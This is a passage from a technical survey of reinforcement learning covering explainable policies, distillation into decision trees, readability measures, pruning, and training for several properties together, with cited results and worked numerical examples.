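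The values are also only as meaningful as the inputs. In the spacecraft game LunarLander, Qian and colleagues found that vertical speed had the most influence on all three of their agents, which makes sense for a landing. In Ms. Pac-Man, the inputs were 16 numbers that a neural network had computed from the screen, so a player would learn very little from a high value for feature 13.

### Testing explanations on people

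Milani and colleagues surveyed 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning and found that only 16 included user studies. A user study may collect only opinions. *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, assessed explainability by whether participants agreed with statements such as that the explanations had helped them understand what the agents were doing. In a more demanding test, people use the explanation to answer a question that has a right answer.

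*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with 100 people. The researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. Participants saw a screen from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision and had to pick that agent's goal. Each screen was used with all four agents, so participants could not identify the goal from the screen alone, and guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Everyone answered four questions for each of four types of explanation and rated how well they understood each type from 1 to 5.

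| Explanation | Correct goal (%) | Self-rated understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0 | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9 | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the agent's next action | 28.7 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5 | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the sentence about the next action almost as well as the video, but their answers based on the sentence were little better than chance. When they were "very confident" in one of these answers, they were right only 21 percent of the time. They rated the reward forecast lowest, but their answers with it were the second most accurate. Much of that advantage came from the agent whose goal was to lose a life, the only one with negative reward forecasts. With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals, which suggests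 that people interpreted the highlighted objects differently from how the network used them.

Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, and that four questions per explanation is not many. The next-action sentence and the saliency map also describe only the immediate decision, so a test about long-term goals puts them at a disadvantage. They might do better if participants were asked what the agent will do next. However, Towers and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that used different questions and also found that people performed poorly but were highly confident. Septon and colleagues asked people to choose the better of two agents, and Huber and colleagues asked them to pick the rewards that mattered most to an agent.

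Explanations can help people predict behaviour. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants asked why a group of agents had not completed a task, and saw a map of the failure with an explanation of which conditions the agents had not met. They then predicted what would happen on a second map. Each person used both the paper's explanations and an older kind, in varied order. Participants answered more questions correctly with the paper's explanations, probably because these covered how the agents depended on one another.

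### Copying a network into a tree

An engineer can replace a network with a readable policy instead of explaining the network. Distillation trains a simple model, the student, to imitate the network, the expert. The student is often a decision tree, in which the answers to a series of questions such as "Is the delay over 12 minutes?" lead to an action.

The obvious method, behaviour cloning, records what the expert does and fits the tree to those records, so the tree learns only from states the expert visits. If it makes one wrong turn, it may reach streets the expert never used, where it is likely to make more mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a student errs in a share $\epsilon$ of the expert's states, its shortfall relative to the expert over an episode of $T$ steps can grow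 in proportion to $T^2\epsilon$. If errors did not lead to further errors, the shortfall would be about $T\epsilon$. With a 1 percent error rate and 100 steps, these formulas give 100 and 1.

Their algorithm, DAgger (dataset aggregation), lets the student act and has the expert correct it:

1. Run the expert and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Fit a tree to the records.
3. Run the tree and record the states that it visits.
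4. Label each of those states with the action the expert would have taken, and add them to the records.
5. Fit a new tree to all the records and return to step 3.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that did best in validation.

The training data now include the states that the tree reaches by mistake, labelled with the expert's actions there. The tree loses roughly at most $uT\epsilon$ in reward relative to the expert, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate on the states the tree itself visits and $u$ is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. $u$ is small if the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, but if one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the guarantee is no better than before.

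DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert as equally serious. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) illustrates the problem with a car that is learning to drive near the edge of a cliff, where some steering errors matter far more than others. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced, gives each state a weight:

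$$w(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a).$$

$V^*(s)$ is the expert's expected return from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return if the student takes action $a$ and the expert then takes over. Suppose that with the expert driving, the van would deliver 40 more parcels on time, on average. On a quiet street, the worst turn reduces this to 39, so the weight is 1. At the bridge ramp, the worst turn reduces it to 10, so the weight is 30. Before fitting each tree, VIPER resamples the records in proportion to these weights, so the ramp appears 30 times as often as an equally common state on the quiet street. The fitted tree then uses more of its branches to choose the correct turn at the ramp.

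The weights are somewhat crude because they depend on the worst action rather than the mistake the tree is likely to make. If two actions at the ramp are equally good and a third is terrible, VIPER still gives a large weight to matching the expert's choice between the two good ones.

On the video game Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to win every point, and DAgger needed 7,967. For an average lead of 20 points instead of 21, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459. On cart-pole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, a tree with a single two-way split got the maximum return. Harder control tasks need much larger trees. On the simulated robot HalfCheetah, a tree of 9,757 nodes earned 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. Bastani and colleagues chose trees mainly because computers can verify them formally,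 and 9,757 nodes may be acceptable for that purpose. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees are not the smallest possible for their level of return.

### Why a close copy can perform badly

Fidelity is the share of situations in which a copy chooses the same action as the original policy. It can rank a worse copy above a better one. Bastani and colleagues construct a task with two possible copies. The first disagrees with the original in a share of states that shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer, yet it receives no reward. The second disagrees much more often but receives nearly as much reward as the original.

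Qian and colleagues found a similar reversal in practice. For ReShap, they recorded 1,000 episodes of each network policy and fitted three kinds of copy to the recorded actions. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. Linear regression computes a single weighted sum and rounds it to the nearest action number. The table gives each copy's return as a percentage of the original's.

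| Game and training algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

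In the last row, the tree chose the same action as the network in 78 percent of states but got less than half the network's return. Logistic regression agreed with the network less often, in 73 percent of states, and got almost twice the network's return.

This can happen for several reasons. Qian and colleagues measured fidelity on states that the network visits, but a copy that makes mistakes soon reaches other states. Even if errors were independent, a copy with 78 percent fidelity would have less than a 1 percent chance of agreeing with the network for 20 steps in a row. Some errors also matter much more than others, since firing the wrong engine is worse just above the ground than high up. The DQN agent was also one of the weaker ones in this game, so a copy that departs from it may fly better. Qian and colleagues did not measure how much each factor contributed. They trained the copies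 only on states the network visited, as in behaviour cloning, and did not test whether DAgger would have improved the tree.

Linear regression fails for a simpler reason. LunarLander numbers the left engine 1, the main engine 2 and the right engine 3. If there are reasons to fire either side engine, the regression averages 1 and 3 to get 2, so the copy fires the main engine.

Which measure matters depends on what the copy is for. The logistic regression's higher return is an advantage if it will land the spacecraft, but if an investigator uses it to explain why the original network crashed, it will give a different action from the network's in 27 percent of the states. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a distilled tree to explain the original policy, which stays in control, so high fidelity is essential.

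An evaluator also has to check that the version of a policy people read is the version that was scored. Qian and colleagues print their trees cut to a depth of three, which allows at most eight final branches, but the returns in the table come from the full trees. They also used the cut version when they asked 50 people to work out a tree's action in four Ms. Pac-Man states. One question gave the value of "feature 2" as 6,909.615. A correct answer shows that someone can follow a branch, but not that they understand why the policy chose that action.

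### Training a tree directly

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes the difference between a trained policy and its simplified version as information loss. An engineer can avoid this loss by training the tree itself with reinforcement learning. This is difficult because the usual training methods rely on small adjustments. If a tree splits on whether the delay is over 12 minutes, changing the threshold to 12.1 usually alters no action, so the algorithm gets no signal about which direction is better. Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with an older method that refits a tree repeatedly during training. After 200,000 practice runs on cart-pole, the older method had reached only 104 out of 200.

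Newer methods replace each yes-or-no question with a gradual one during training:

$$y = \sigma\big(\alpha(wx - b)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $w$ and $b$ set the threshold, and $\sigma$ is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1, more steeply when $\alpha$ is large. Moving the threshold now changes $y$ slightly, so training can improve the threshold. But if the tree stays gradual until training ends, converting it to yes-or-no questions can itself lose information.

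*Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces iTRACE, which makes yes-or-no decisions throughout and uses the smooth curve only to calculate the adjustments. To avoid meaningless inputs, it uses a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to generate named inputs from pictures of a game. For a skiing game, these included the positions of the next gate and the nearest tree, and the skier's horizontal speed. The model then writes code to measure these inputs, and a small neural network learns to imitate that code because running the full image analysis at every step would be too slow.

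The resulting policies matched networks that worked from the raw images and beat ordinary networks that used the same named inputs. They are not completely readable, because each branch ends in short weighted sums instead of a fixed action, and the positions come from a neural network that may misread the screen.

### Scoring readability without asking people

User studies are slow and expensive, so few researchers can test thousands of policies on people. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) proposes two substitutes that a computer can measure. It uses the time a policy takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working out one action by hand, and the size of the policy's program in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

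They distilled existing expert networks into about 40,000 policies: 35,000 for classic control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. The Atari policies used the positions of objects instead of raw images. There were 15 classes of policy:

- Linear policies, which compute weighted sums of the inputs.
- Decision trees in five sizes, from 4 to 128 nodes.
- Oblique trees in the same five sizes, whose questions can combine several inputs.
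- Small neural networks in four sizes, from two layers of 2 units to two layers of 16.

To compare policies fairly, Kohler and colleagues rewrote them as plain Python programs that carry out one simple operation after another, which they call unfolding. The linear policy for MountainCar, a task where a car must drive up a hill, becomes three lines that each multiply the car's position and speed by fixed numbers, followed by instructions to pick the largest result. Without unfolding, policies in the same class had almost the same measured readability whatever their size, because software libraries hide the individual operations.

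DAgger produced better copies than behaviour cloning on both the classic tasks and the robots. The copies almost always matched the expert on classic tasks, but on average fell short of it on robots and Atari games. Kohler and colleagues then took the best policy of each class in each environment and ran it for 100 new episodes. Four environments show how much the results varied:

| Environment | Numbers in the state | Result |
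|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 | A small neural network had the best trade-off, and more readable policies lost no return up to a point |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | Some fairly readable policies reached the target return |
| Pong | 20 | A tree had the best trade-off, and the least readable policies missed the target |
| Seaquest | 180 | No policy reached the target |

A readable policy therefore doesn't have to earn a lower return, and sometimes it earns a higher one. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can stop a policy from overfitting, or learning accidental details of its training data. But the Pong expert was a large neural network, so the result shows which small policies imitation could find rather than what large networks can do. A policy can also reach the target return without matching the expert. The target for HalfCheetah was 3,000, and networks trained with the algorithm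 that produced its expert can earn almost three times as much.

No class of policy was best on every task. Neural networks tended to get more reward on classic tasks, and trees tended to get more on Atari games. Trees were more readable when measured by time, since choosing an action uses only one branch, but a neural network could be more readable than a tree when measured by size. In a statistical model of what made good policies readable, the number of values in the state was the best predictor of both measures, accounting for 81 percent of the predictive importance for time and 36 percent for size.

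These measures are a limited stand-in for human judgement. Kohler and colleagues did not ask anyone to read the 40,000 policies, but they checked that the measures lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than formulas. A computer multiplies by 22.592 about as easily as it compares two numbers, whereas most people need a calculator for the multiplication. Size in bytes ignores meaning, so renaming an input from `s[3]` to `vertical_speed` makes the program longer even though it becomes easier to read. The measures are most useful for narrowing thousands of candidates to a few that researchers can test on people.

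### Pruning and the price of readability

The price of readability is the return lost by using a policy that people can follow instead of the best available one. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled ten networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves, which are the end points where a tree gives its action. These are six of their results:

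| Task | Network's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLander with continuous engine power | 262 | 236 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees did about as well as the networks on the easier tasks but lost around half the return on the two harder robots. Ringer and Tokic think 1,024 leaves were probably too few for those robots. But a tree with 1,024 leaves is already far too large for most people to read, so these figures understate the return lost by using a policy that someone can follow.

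Ringer and Tokic tested two standard ways of pruning trees to make them smaller. One limits a tree's depth, and the other stops splitting a branch once nearly all its examples have the same action. They also designed a method that runs the tree, counts how often each node is used, removes a batch of the least-used nodes and measures the return again. If the return falls too far, the method restores the batch and tries removing each half separately, which protects nodes that are rarely used but important. This method did better than the standard ones in most environments.

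On LunarLander with continuous engine power, the pruned trees kept these shares of the network's return:

| Leaves | Return | Share of the network's return (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4 |
| 31 | 168.2 | 63.9 |

Return didn't fall steadily as the trees got smaller. The tree with 32 leaves beat the one with 126, but removing one more leaf lowered the return by 38 points. Returns also varied a lot between episodes, so part of these differences may be chance. An engineer therefore has to test trees of many sizes and retest the most promising one on new episodes. Ringer and Tokic did not test whether people can follow any of these trees, and they note that a larger tree with familiar inputs may be easier to understand than a smaller one.

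Pruning by use can also remove rules for situations that never occur in the test runs, such as a closed bridge. To keep those rules, the engineer has to include days with a closed bridge in those runs.

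## Training for two or more properties together

Pruning a decision tree can make a policy easier to read but worse at handling changes such as a closed bridge. Training for one property often affects others, sometimes for the better, so an engineer who needs several has to train and test for them together.

### Where properties help each other and where they conflict

Readability makes robustness easier to prove. Bastani and colleagues checked a VIPER tree for Pong by finding, for each leaf with a different action, the state closest to the current one that leads to that leaf. The shortest of these distances is exactly how large an error must be to change the tree's action. If the van's tree tests only whether the delay is over 12 minutes and the reading is 9, no error smaller than 3 minutes changes the route. A readable tree isn't necessarily robust, though, since at a reading of 11.9 minutes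 an error of just over 0.1 minutes is enough. The check also covers one decision at a time, not the return over an episode.

Robustness and explainability can conflict when robustness requires memory. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of learned adversaries, the policies with the best worst-case returns used a network with memory. To predict such a policy's next action, a person has to know its earlier observations.

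Readable policies can also help people find failures of generalisation before they cause harm. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) found that Pong agents had learned to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The computer opponent tracks the ball, so its paddle was a reliable cue during training, but agents that depended on it failed once the researchers hid the opponent. With a policy built from named inputs, the researchers could see the mistake and correct it by removing the opponent's paddle from the inputs. But a short policy may also lack inputs that it needs in other conditions, as the van's nine rules do when the bridge closes.

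Robustness and generalisation overlap in maximum-entropy training, which rewards a policy for keeping its actions random:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t + \alpha H\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big].$$

$H$ is the entropy, a measure of randomness, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Eysenbach and Levine proved in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) that this kind of training maximises a lower bound on the worst-case return over certain changes to the reward and, with an adjusted reward, to the transitions. In one experiment, a simulated arm learned to push an object to a goal, and the researchers then put an obstacle in the way. The policy trained with the entropy bonus had learned several routes and often got round the obstacle. However, the engineer can't freely choose which changes the bound covers, and Ghosh and colleagues' warning about general bonuses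 for randomness still applies.

In their 2025 work on policy optimisation, Li and colleagues argue for a link that runs through curvature, which is how sharply the return falls when the policy's weights change slightly. In supervised learning, researchers often associate low curvature with good generalisation. Let $x$, between 0 and 1, measure how sharply the return responds to changes in the false observations. Their bound on the squared curvature of a robustly trained policy can be written as

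$$\text{curvature}^2 \le a\,\frac{x}{1-x},$$

where $a$ is the corresponding bound for ordinary training. At $x = 0.2$ the bound is a quarter of $a$, at 0.5 it equals $a$, and at 0.8 it is four times $a$. Robustness would therefore help generalisation only if there is enough of it. The evidence for this is weak. The proof assumes a learning rate so high that plain gradient steps would not settle at the policy at all, and the paper's main experiments attack policies in the environments they trained in. Korkmaz's finding that robustly trained policies coped worse with changes in brightness and rotation points the other way.

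A policy that is fair in training can become unfair when conditions or the population change. On a normal day, the van's network delivers 24 parcels on time in each district. With the bridge closed, it delivers 45 in total; suppose 29 of those are in the harbour and 16 on the hill. If the bridge closes on one day in 20, the average gap is 13/20 = 0.65 parcels, which would satisfy a limit of 1. If the closure becomes permanent, the gap is 13 every day. To guard against this, the engineer has to impose the limit on each condition separately.

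Fairness and robustness also share some mathematics. Siddique and colleagues write Gini welfare as the minimum weighted sum of returns over all the ways of assigning the weights to people, so maximising it is a worst-case problem in which the adversary chooses whose return counts most. With weights 2 and 1, for example, the returns (3, 1) score either 7 or 5, depending on who gets the larger weight, so their welfare is 5. The returns (2, 3) score 7 or 8, so their welfare is 7.

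Readable policies can make unfairness easier to spot. Anyone who reads the rule "serve the harbour first" can see that everyone else has to wait. However, some fairness methods make policies harder to read. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025), which concerns rules for assigning treatments, distinguishes action fairness (fair treatments) from value fairness (fair results). One way to achieve action fairness is to adjust the inputs until they are independent of sensitive attributes. But a rule based on adjusted income, for example, is harder to apply by hand than one based on income, and two people with the same income may get different decisions.

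### Several limits at once

The multiplier loop extends to several limits by giving each one its own price:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i\,\big(C_i(\pi) - d_i\big).$$

Each multiplier rises or falls according to its own limit. The training loop can fail if the limits are incompatible, even if each is easy to meet alone.

Suppose the warehouse robot serves a near workbench and a far one. The fast policy A crosses a busy aisle to serve both, while the cautious policy B mostly avoids the aisle.

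| | Return | Near-collisions (limit 2) | Gap between benches (limit 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Policy B | 6 | 1 | 6 |

B meets the collision limit and A meets the gap limit. If the robot uses A for a share $p$ of its shifts, the collision limit requires $1 + 3p \le 2$, so $p$ can be at most 1/3. The gap limit requires $6 - 5p \le 2$, so $p$ must be at least 4/5. No mixture satisfies both. With a step size of 0.5, the loop runs as follows:

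| Round | Collision multiplier | Gap multiplier | Score of A | Score of B | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 | A |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | B |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | −7.5 | A |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −5.5 | A |
| 6 | 3.5 | 1 | −5 | −3.5 | B |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | −5 | −15 | A |
| 8 | 4 | 2.5 | −8.5 | −13 | A |
| 9 | 5 | 2 | −12 | −11 | B |

With the collision limit alone, the multiplier kept returning to the same values. With both limits, the two multipliers rise without bound, and their ratio approaches 5 to 3. We can use this ratio to show that the limits are incompatible. Five times the excess in collisions plus three times the excess in the gap is 5 × 2 − 3 × 1 = 7 for A and −5 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 7 for B, so it is 7 for every mixture. A policy that met both limits would have a total of zero or less. To make the limits compatible, the warehouse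 would have to raise the collision limit by at least 7/5, to 3.4, or the gap limit by at least 7/3, to about 4.3.

In a real system, growing multipliers suggest that no policy can meet all the limits, but they don't prove it, because training may have failed to find one that does. The engineer can check by removing the reward and training only to reduce the violations. If one cost is recorded per shift and another per year, the same step size also moves their multipliers at very different speeds. Dividing each cost by its limit before training reduces this problem.

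### Limits that must hold in the worst case

A robust constrained MDP requires the limits to hold under every set of transition probabilities in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi, P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}} C_i(\pi, P) \le d_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

Ganguly (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, points out that the worst conditions for the return may not be the worst for a constraint, so standard robust value iteration can't simply run on a combination of the two. For example, suppose a delivery policy has these results, with a limit of 2 near-collisions:

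| | Heavy traffic | Clear roads |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels on time | 30 | 48 |
| Near-collisions | 1 | 3 |

With a multiplier of 0, an adversary that minimises the combined score chooses heavy traffic. The policy meets its limit there, so the multiplier stays at 0 and the training loop never detects the violation on clear roads. Ganguly avoids this by switching between two goals:

1. Find the conditions that are worst for the constraint under the current policy.
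2. If the policy breaks the limit there, change it to reduce the violation.
3. If it meets the limit, find the conditions that are worst for the return and improve the return there.
4. Repeat.

Ganguly proves that, after a number of iterations proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, the algorithm finds a policy that meets the constraint and has a return within $\epsilon$ of the best. Reducing the error tenfold can therefore take a hundred times as many iterations.

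*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) allows several constraints and, unlike the ordinary multiplier method, does not assume that the maximum and minimum can be swapped. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) keeps the Lagrangian and trains both the policy and an adversarial transition model on it. Mirror descent multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its estimated value, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With two equally likely actions whose values differ by 1 and a step size of 0.5, the better action's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.62. Bossens and Nitanda report significant improvements over ordinary policy optimisation in robustness tests.

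A wide uncertainty set can make the limits impossible to meet. If the set includes an icy road on which every policy averages at least 2.5 near-collisions, no policy can satisfy a limit of 2, even if such ice is very rare.

### Training a set of policies

Instead of fixing limits or weights beforehand, an engineer can train policies for many different trade-offs. The convex coverage set contains every policy that is best for some fixed weighting of the objectives. The Envelope algorithm learns this set with a single network:

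1. Give the network the current state and a list of weights, and have it estimate a separate return for each objective and action.
2. Run it with randomly chosen weights and store the results.
3. Train it on the stored steps, drawing new weights each time. One step can serve many weightings, because the weights don't affect what the environment did.
4. For the next state, use the returns of the action with the highest weighted sum.
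5. After training, let the user enter weights and obtain the corresponding policy.

Siddique and colleagues replace the weighted sum in step 4 with Gini welfare. They prove that the convex coverage set always contains a policy with the highest Gini welfare. The result holds only if the set includes random mixtures of policies. In the earlier taxi example, the set leaves out the plan with one ride in each district but includes the coin toss, which has higher Gini welfare on average.

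They measured the quality of each set by its hypervolume, which is the volume of outcomes, measured from a poor reference point, that at least one policy in the set matches or beats. F-MDQ is their basic method, and FNS-MDQ adds random choice and memory of past rewards. The table gives each set's hypervolume followed by its number of policies. Hypervolumes can only be compared within a column.

| Method | Species conservation | Resource gathering |
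|---|---|---|
| PCN | 1.81 / 19.7 | 11.69 / 6.0 |
| GPI | 2.82 / 12.0 | 7.33 / 43.0 |
| Envelope | 2.35 / 5.6 | 17.51 / 19.8 |
| F-MDQ | 2.22 / 6.6 | 16.92 / 31.3 |
| FNS-MDQ | 2.91 / 15.4 | 24.40 / 36.1 |

In both tasks, the method with the most policies had the smallest hypervolume, so a larger set of policies isn't necessarily better. Gini welfare alone gave a slightly smaller hypervolume than Envelope, but the additions in FNS-MDQ raised it above Envelope's. In a third task, with seven products to advertise, the differences between methods were much smaller than the variation between runs.

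Siddique and colleagues warn that weighted sums may favour dominant objectives. If one return is daily revenue of about 2,000 euros and another is a satisfaction score between 0 and 1, equal weights make satisfaction almost irrelevant. An engineer can rescale each return by its observed range, but that range may change as the policies improve.

### Gradients that pull in opposite directions

An update that improves one property can damage another. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, by Yu and colleagues (2020), introduced a widely used remedy called PCGrad. If two gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ have a negative dot product, PCGrad removes the part of each that opposes the other:

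$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2}\, g_2.$$

Suppose a policy has two weights, the gradient for the return is (10, 0), and the gradient for fairness is (−1, 1). A small step along their sum, (9, 1), raises the return but reduces fairness, since (9, 1) · (−1, 1) = −8. PCGrad changes the gradients to (5, 5) and (0, 1), which add up to (5, 6). A small step along this new sum improves both properties, since its dot products with the original gradients are 50 and 1. In Yu and colleagues' experiments on simulated robot arms, training with PCGrad was a more efficient way to learn several tasks than training on the plain sum.

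If the gradients are exactly opposed, such as (10, 0) and (−1, 0), PCGrad reduces both to zero and training stops. The resulting trade-off depends partly on where training started, not on anyone's preference. PCGrad also doesn't enforce limits, so a firm requirement still needs a constraint.

### The smallest tree that works everywhere

The van's nine rules may fail when the bridge closes because no set of nine rules would work, or because one exists but nobody has found it. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can determine which is true when the engineer has an exact, finite model of the task. The method searches for a policy that has a permitted form and reaches a required value in every listed environment.

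A logic solver fixes some of the policy's choices, and a model checker calculates an upper bound on the value that any completion could reach. To make this calculation easy, the checker allows any action in each state where the choice is still open, even if the resulting policy would break the required form. If the bound is too low, the solver can discard every policy with those fixed choices. In one illustration, a beetle must move in the same direction on all floor tiles of the same colour. Once the solver has fixed north on yellow, south on red and west on blue, the checker proves that the beetle can't succeed, whatever it does on the remaining colour.

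Repeating the search with different tree sizes finds the smallest tree that works in every environment, or proves that no tree of a given size does. Heck and colleagues describe their method as the first that can do this effectively. On a few hundred benchmark problems, it was orders of magnitude faster than encoding the whole problem at once. In the worst case, it may still have to consider an enormous number of combinations.

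### Explaining which actions are unsafe

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine a safety guarantee with explanations. They leave the policy as a neural network and explain its shield, which here blocks unsafe actions. From a model of the environment, they calculate the risk of each action:

$$\text{risk}(s, a, h) = \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\ \text{risk}(s', h-1).$$

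Here $\text{risk}(s', h-1)$ is the probability of a safety violation within the remaining $h-1$ steps if the agent behaves as safely as possible from then on. The engineer sets a threshold for acceptable risk, which puts every state in one of four categories:

- Safe: every action is within the threshold, and the shield allows them all.
- Critical: some actions exceed it, and the shield blocks those.
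- Dangerous: every action exceeds it, and the shield allows only the least risky.
- Unsafe: the violation has already happened.

The explanation has three levels. In an example with a car 4 metres from an obstacle, the first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. A second tree shows that the car has to brake because the distance is under 5 metres. If the user asks why the car can't keep its speed, a third tree shows that the gap would shrink to 2 metres, after which even braking would lead to a collision within two steps. When outcomes are uncertain, this third tree lists the most likely accidents until their combined probability exceeds the threshold.

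The first two kinds of tree reproduce the shield exactly, so they avoid the problem of low fidelity. The table compares their sizes in simulated driving and aircraft taxiing:

| Task | Entries in the shield's table | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the first-level tree | Average nodes in a second-level tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
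| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing on slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Most of the reduction comes from replacing the table with any tree. Splitting the explanation into levels helps greatly when speed varies but hardly at all when it is fixed. The average of 33 nodes includes one tree with 81. For the largest task, the paper's appendix gives slightly under 70 nodes for the first level and an average of 36 for the second, which differ from the sizes in its main table.

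The shield also helped training. On a slippery grid with holes, agents with a shield learned to reach the goal, while those without one stayed in the safe area near the start. But the shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. In the three-lane task with variable speed, the shielded agent crashed a few times even though the threshold was zero, because the model did not match the simulator exactly.

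The small trees depend on inputs that people designed, such as the distance left before the car must act. Rieder and colleagues say that one more such input would greatly shrink the largest tree, but designing it takes detailed knowledge of the task. They measured tree size but have not yet tested whether people understand the explanations. The trees also don't explain why the network prefers one permitted action to another.

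### A readable model for changing preferences

Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, address a different kind of robustness, to changes in preferences. For example, a doctor may want to shrink a tumour as fast as possible in one patient and limit side effects in another. Sharma and colleagues train a simple model of how the patient responds to treatment, which a planner can use to calculate a policy for each preference.

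A simple model can't capture everything, so its designers have to choose which errors to accept. Ordinary training minimises prediction errors. Decision-focused training maximises the return of the resulting policy, but only for one reward. Robust decision-focused training, the method that Sharma and colleagues propose, chooses the model's parameters $\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[J_w(\theta)\big] + \lambda\,\big(J_{\bar{w}}(\theta) - \delta\big).$$

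The first term is the average return over the range of preferences $w$. The second uses a multiplier to keep the return for the original preference $\bar{w}$ above a floor $\delta$. The algorithm plans a policy for each preference on a grid, measures each policy's return in an accurate simulator, and adjusts the model. Because the algorithm maximises an average, it does not guarantee a good result for the worst preference.

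The method can gain robustness while losing little return on the original preference, because several models may give the same return for that preference and very different returns for others. In a cancer simulator, it kept 95 percent of the decision-focused return on the original preference even without the second term. With the floor set at 100 percent, it still had a higher average return across preferences. For patients limited to four to six doses, it reduced tumour diameter by about 35 percent, compared with 20 percent for decision-focused training. When more doses were allowed, both reduced it by about 50 percent. The method also transferred best in a study of low blood pressure using records of 5,939 intensive-care stays, although those returns were estimated from past treatment rather than measured in patients the policy treated.

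The readable model is partly false, however. These are some of the coefficients it uses to predict the next drug concentration, along with its typical error:

| | Ordinary training | Decision-focused | Robust decision-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of current concentration | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Effect of time | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.13 |
| Typical prediction error | 0.14 | 3.94 | 1.70 |

The ordinary model correctly shows that time has no separate effect. The robust model overestimates the concentration late in treatment, so the planner holds back doses when side effects matter. That error helps the policy, but a doctor who read the coefficients as facts about the drug would be misled. Sharma and colleagues present easy inspection as a safeguard because experts can spot relationships that make no sense, but correcting this one may make the policy worse.

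### Three or four properties at once

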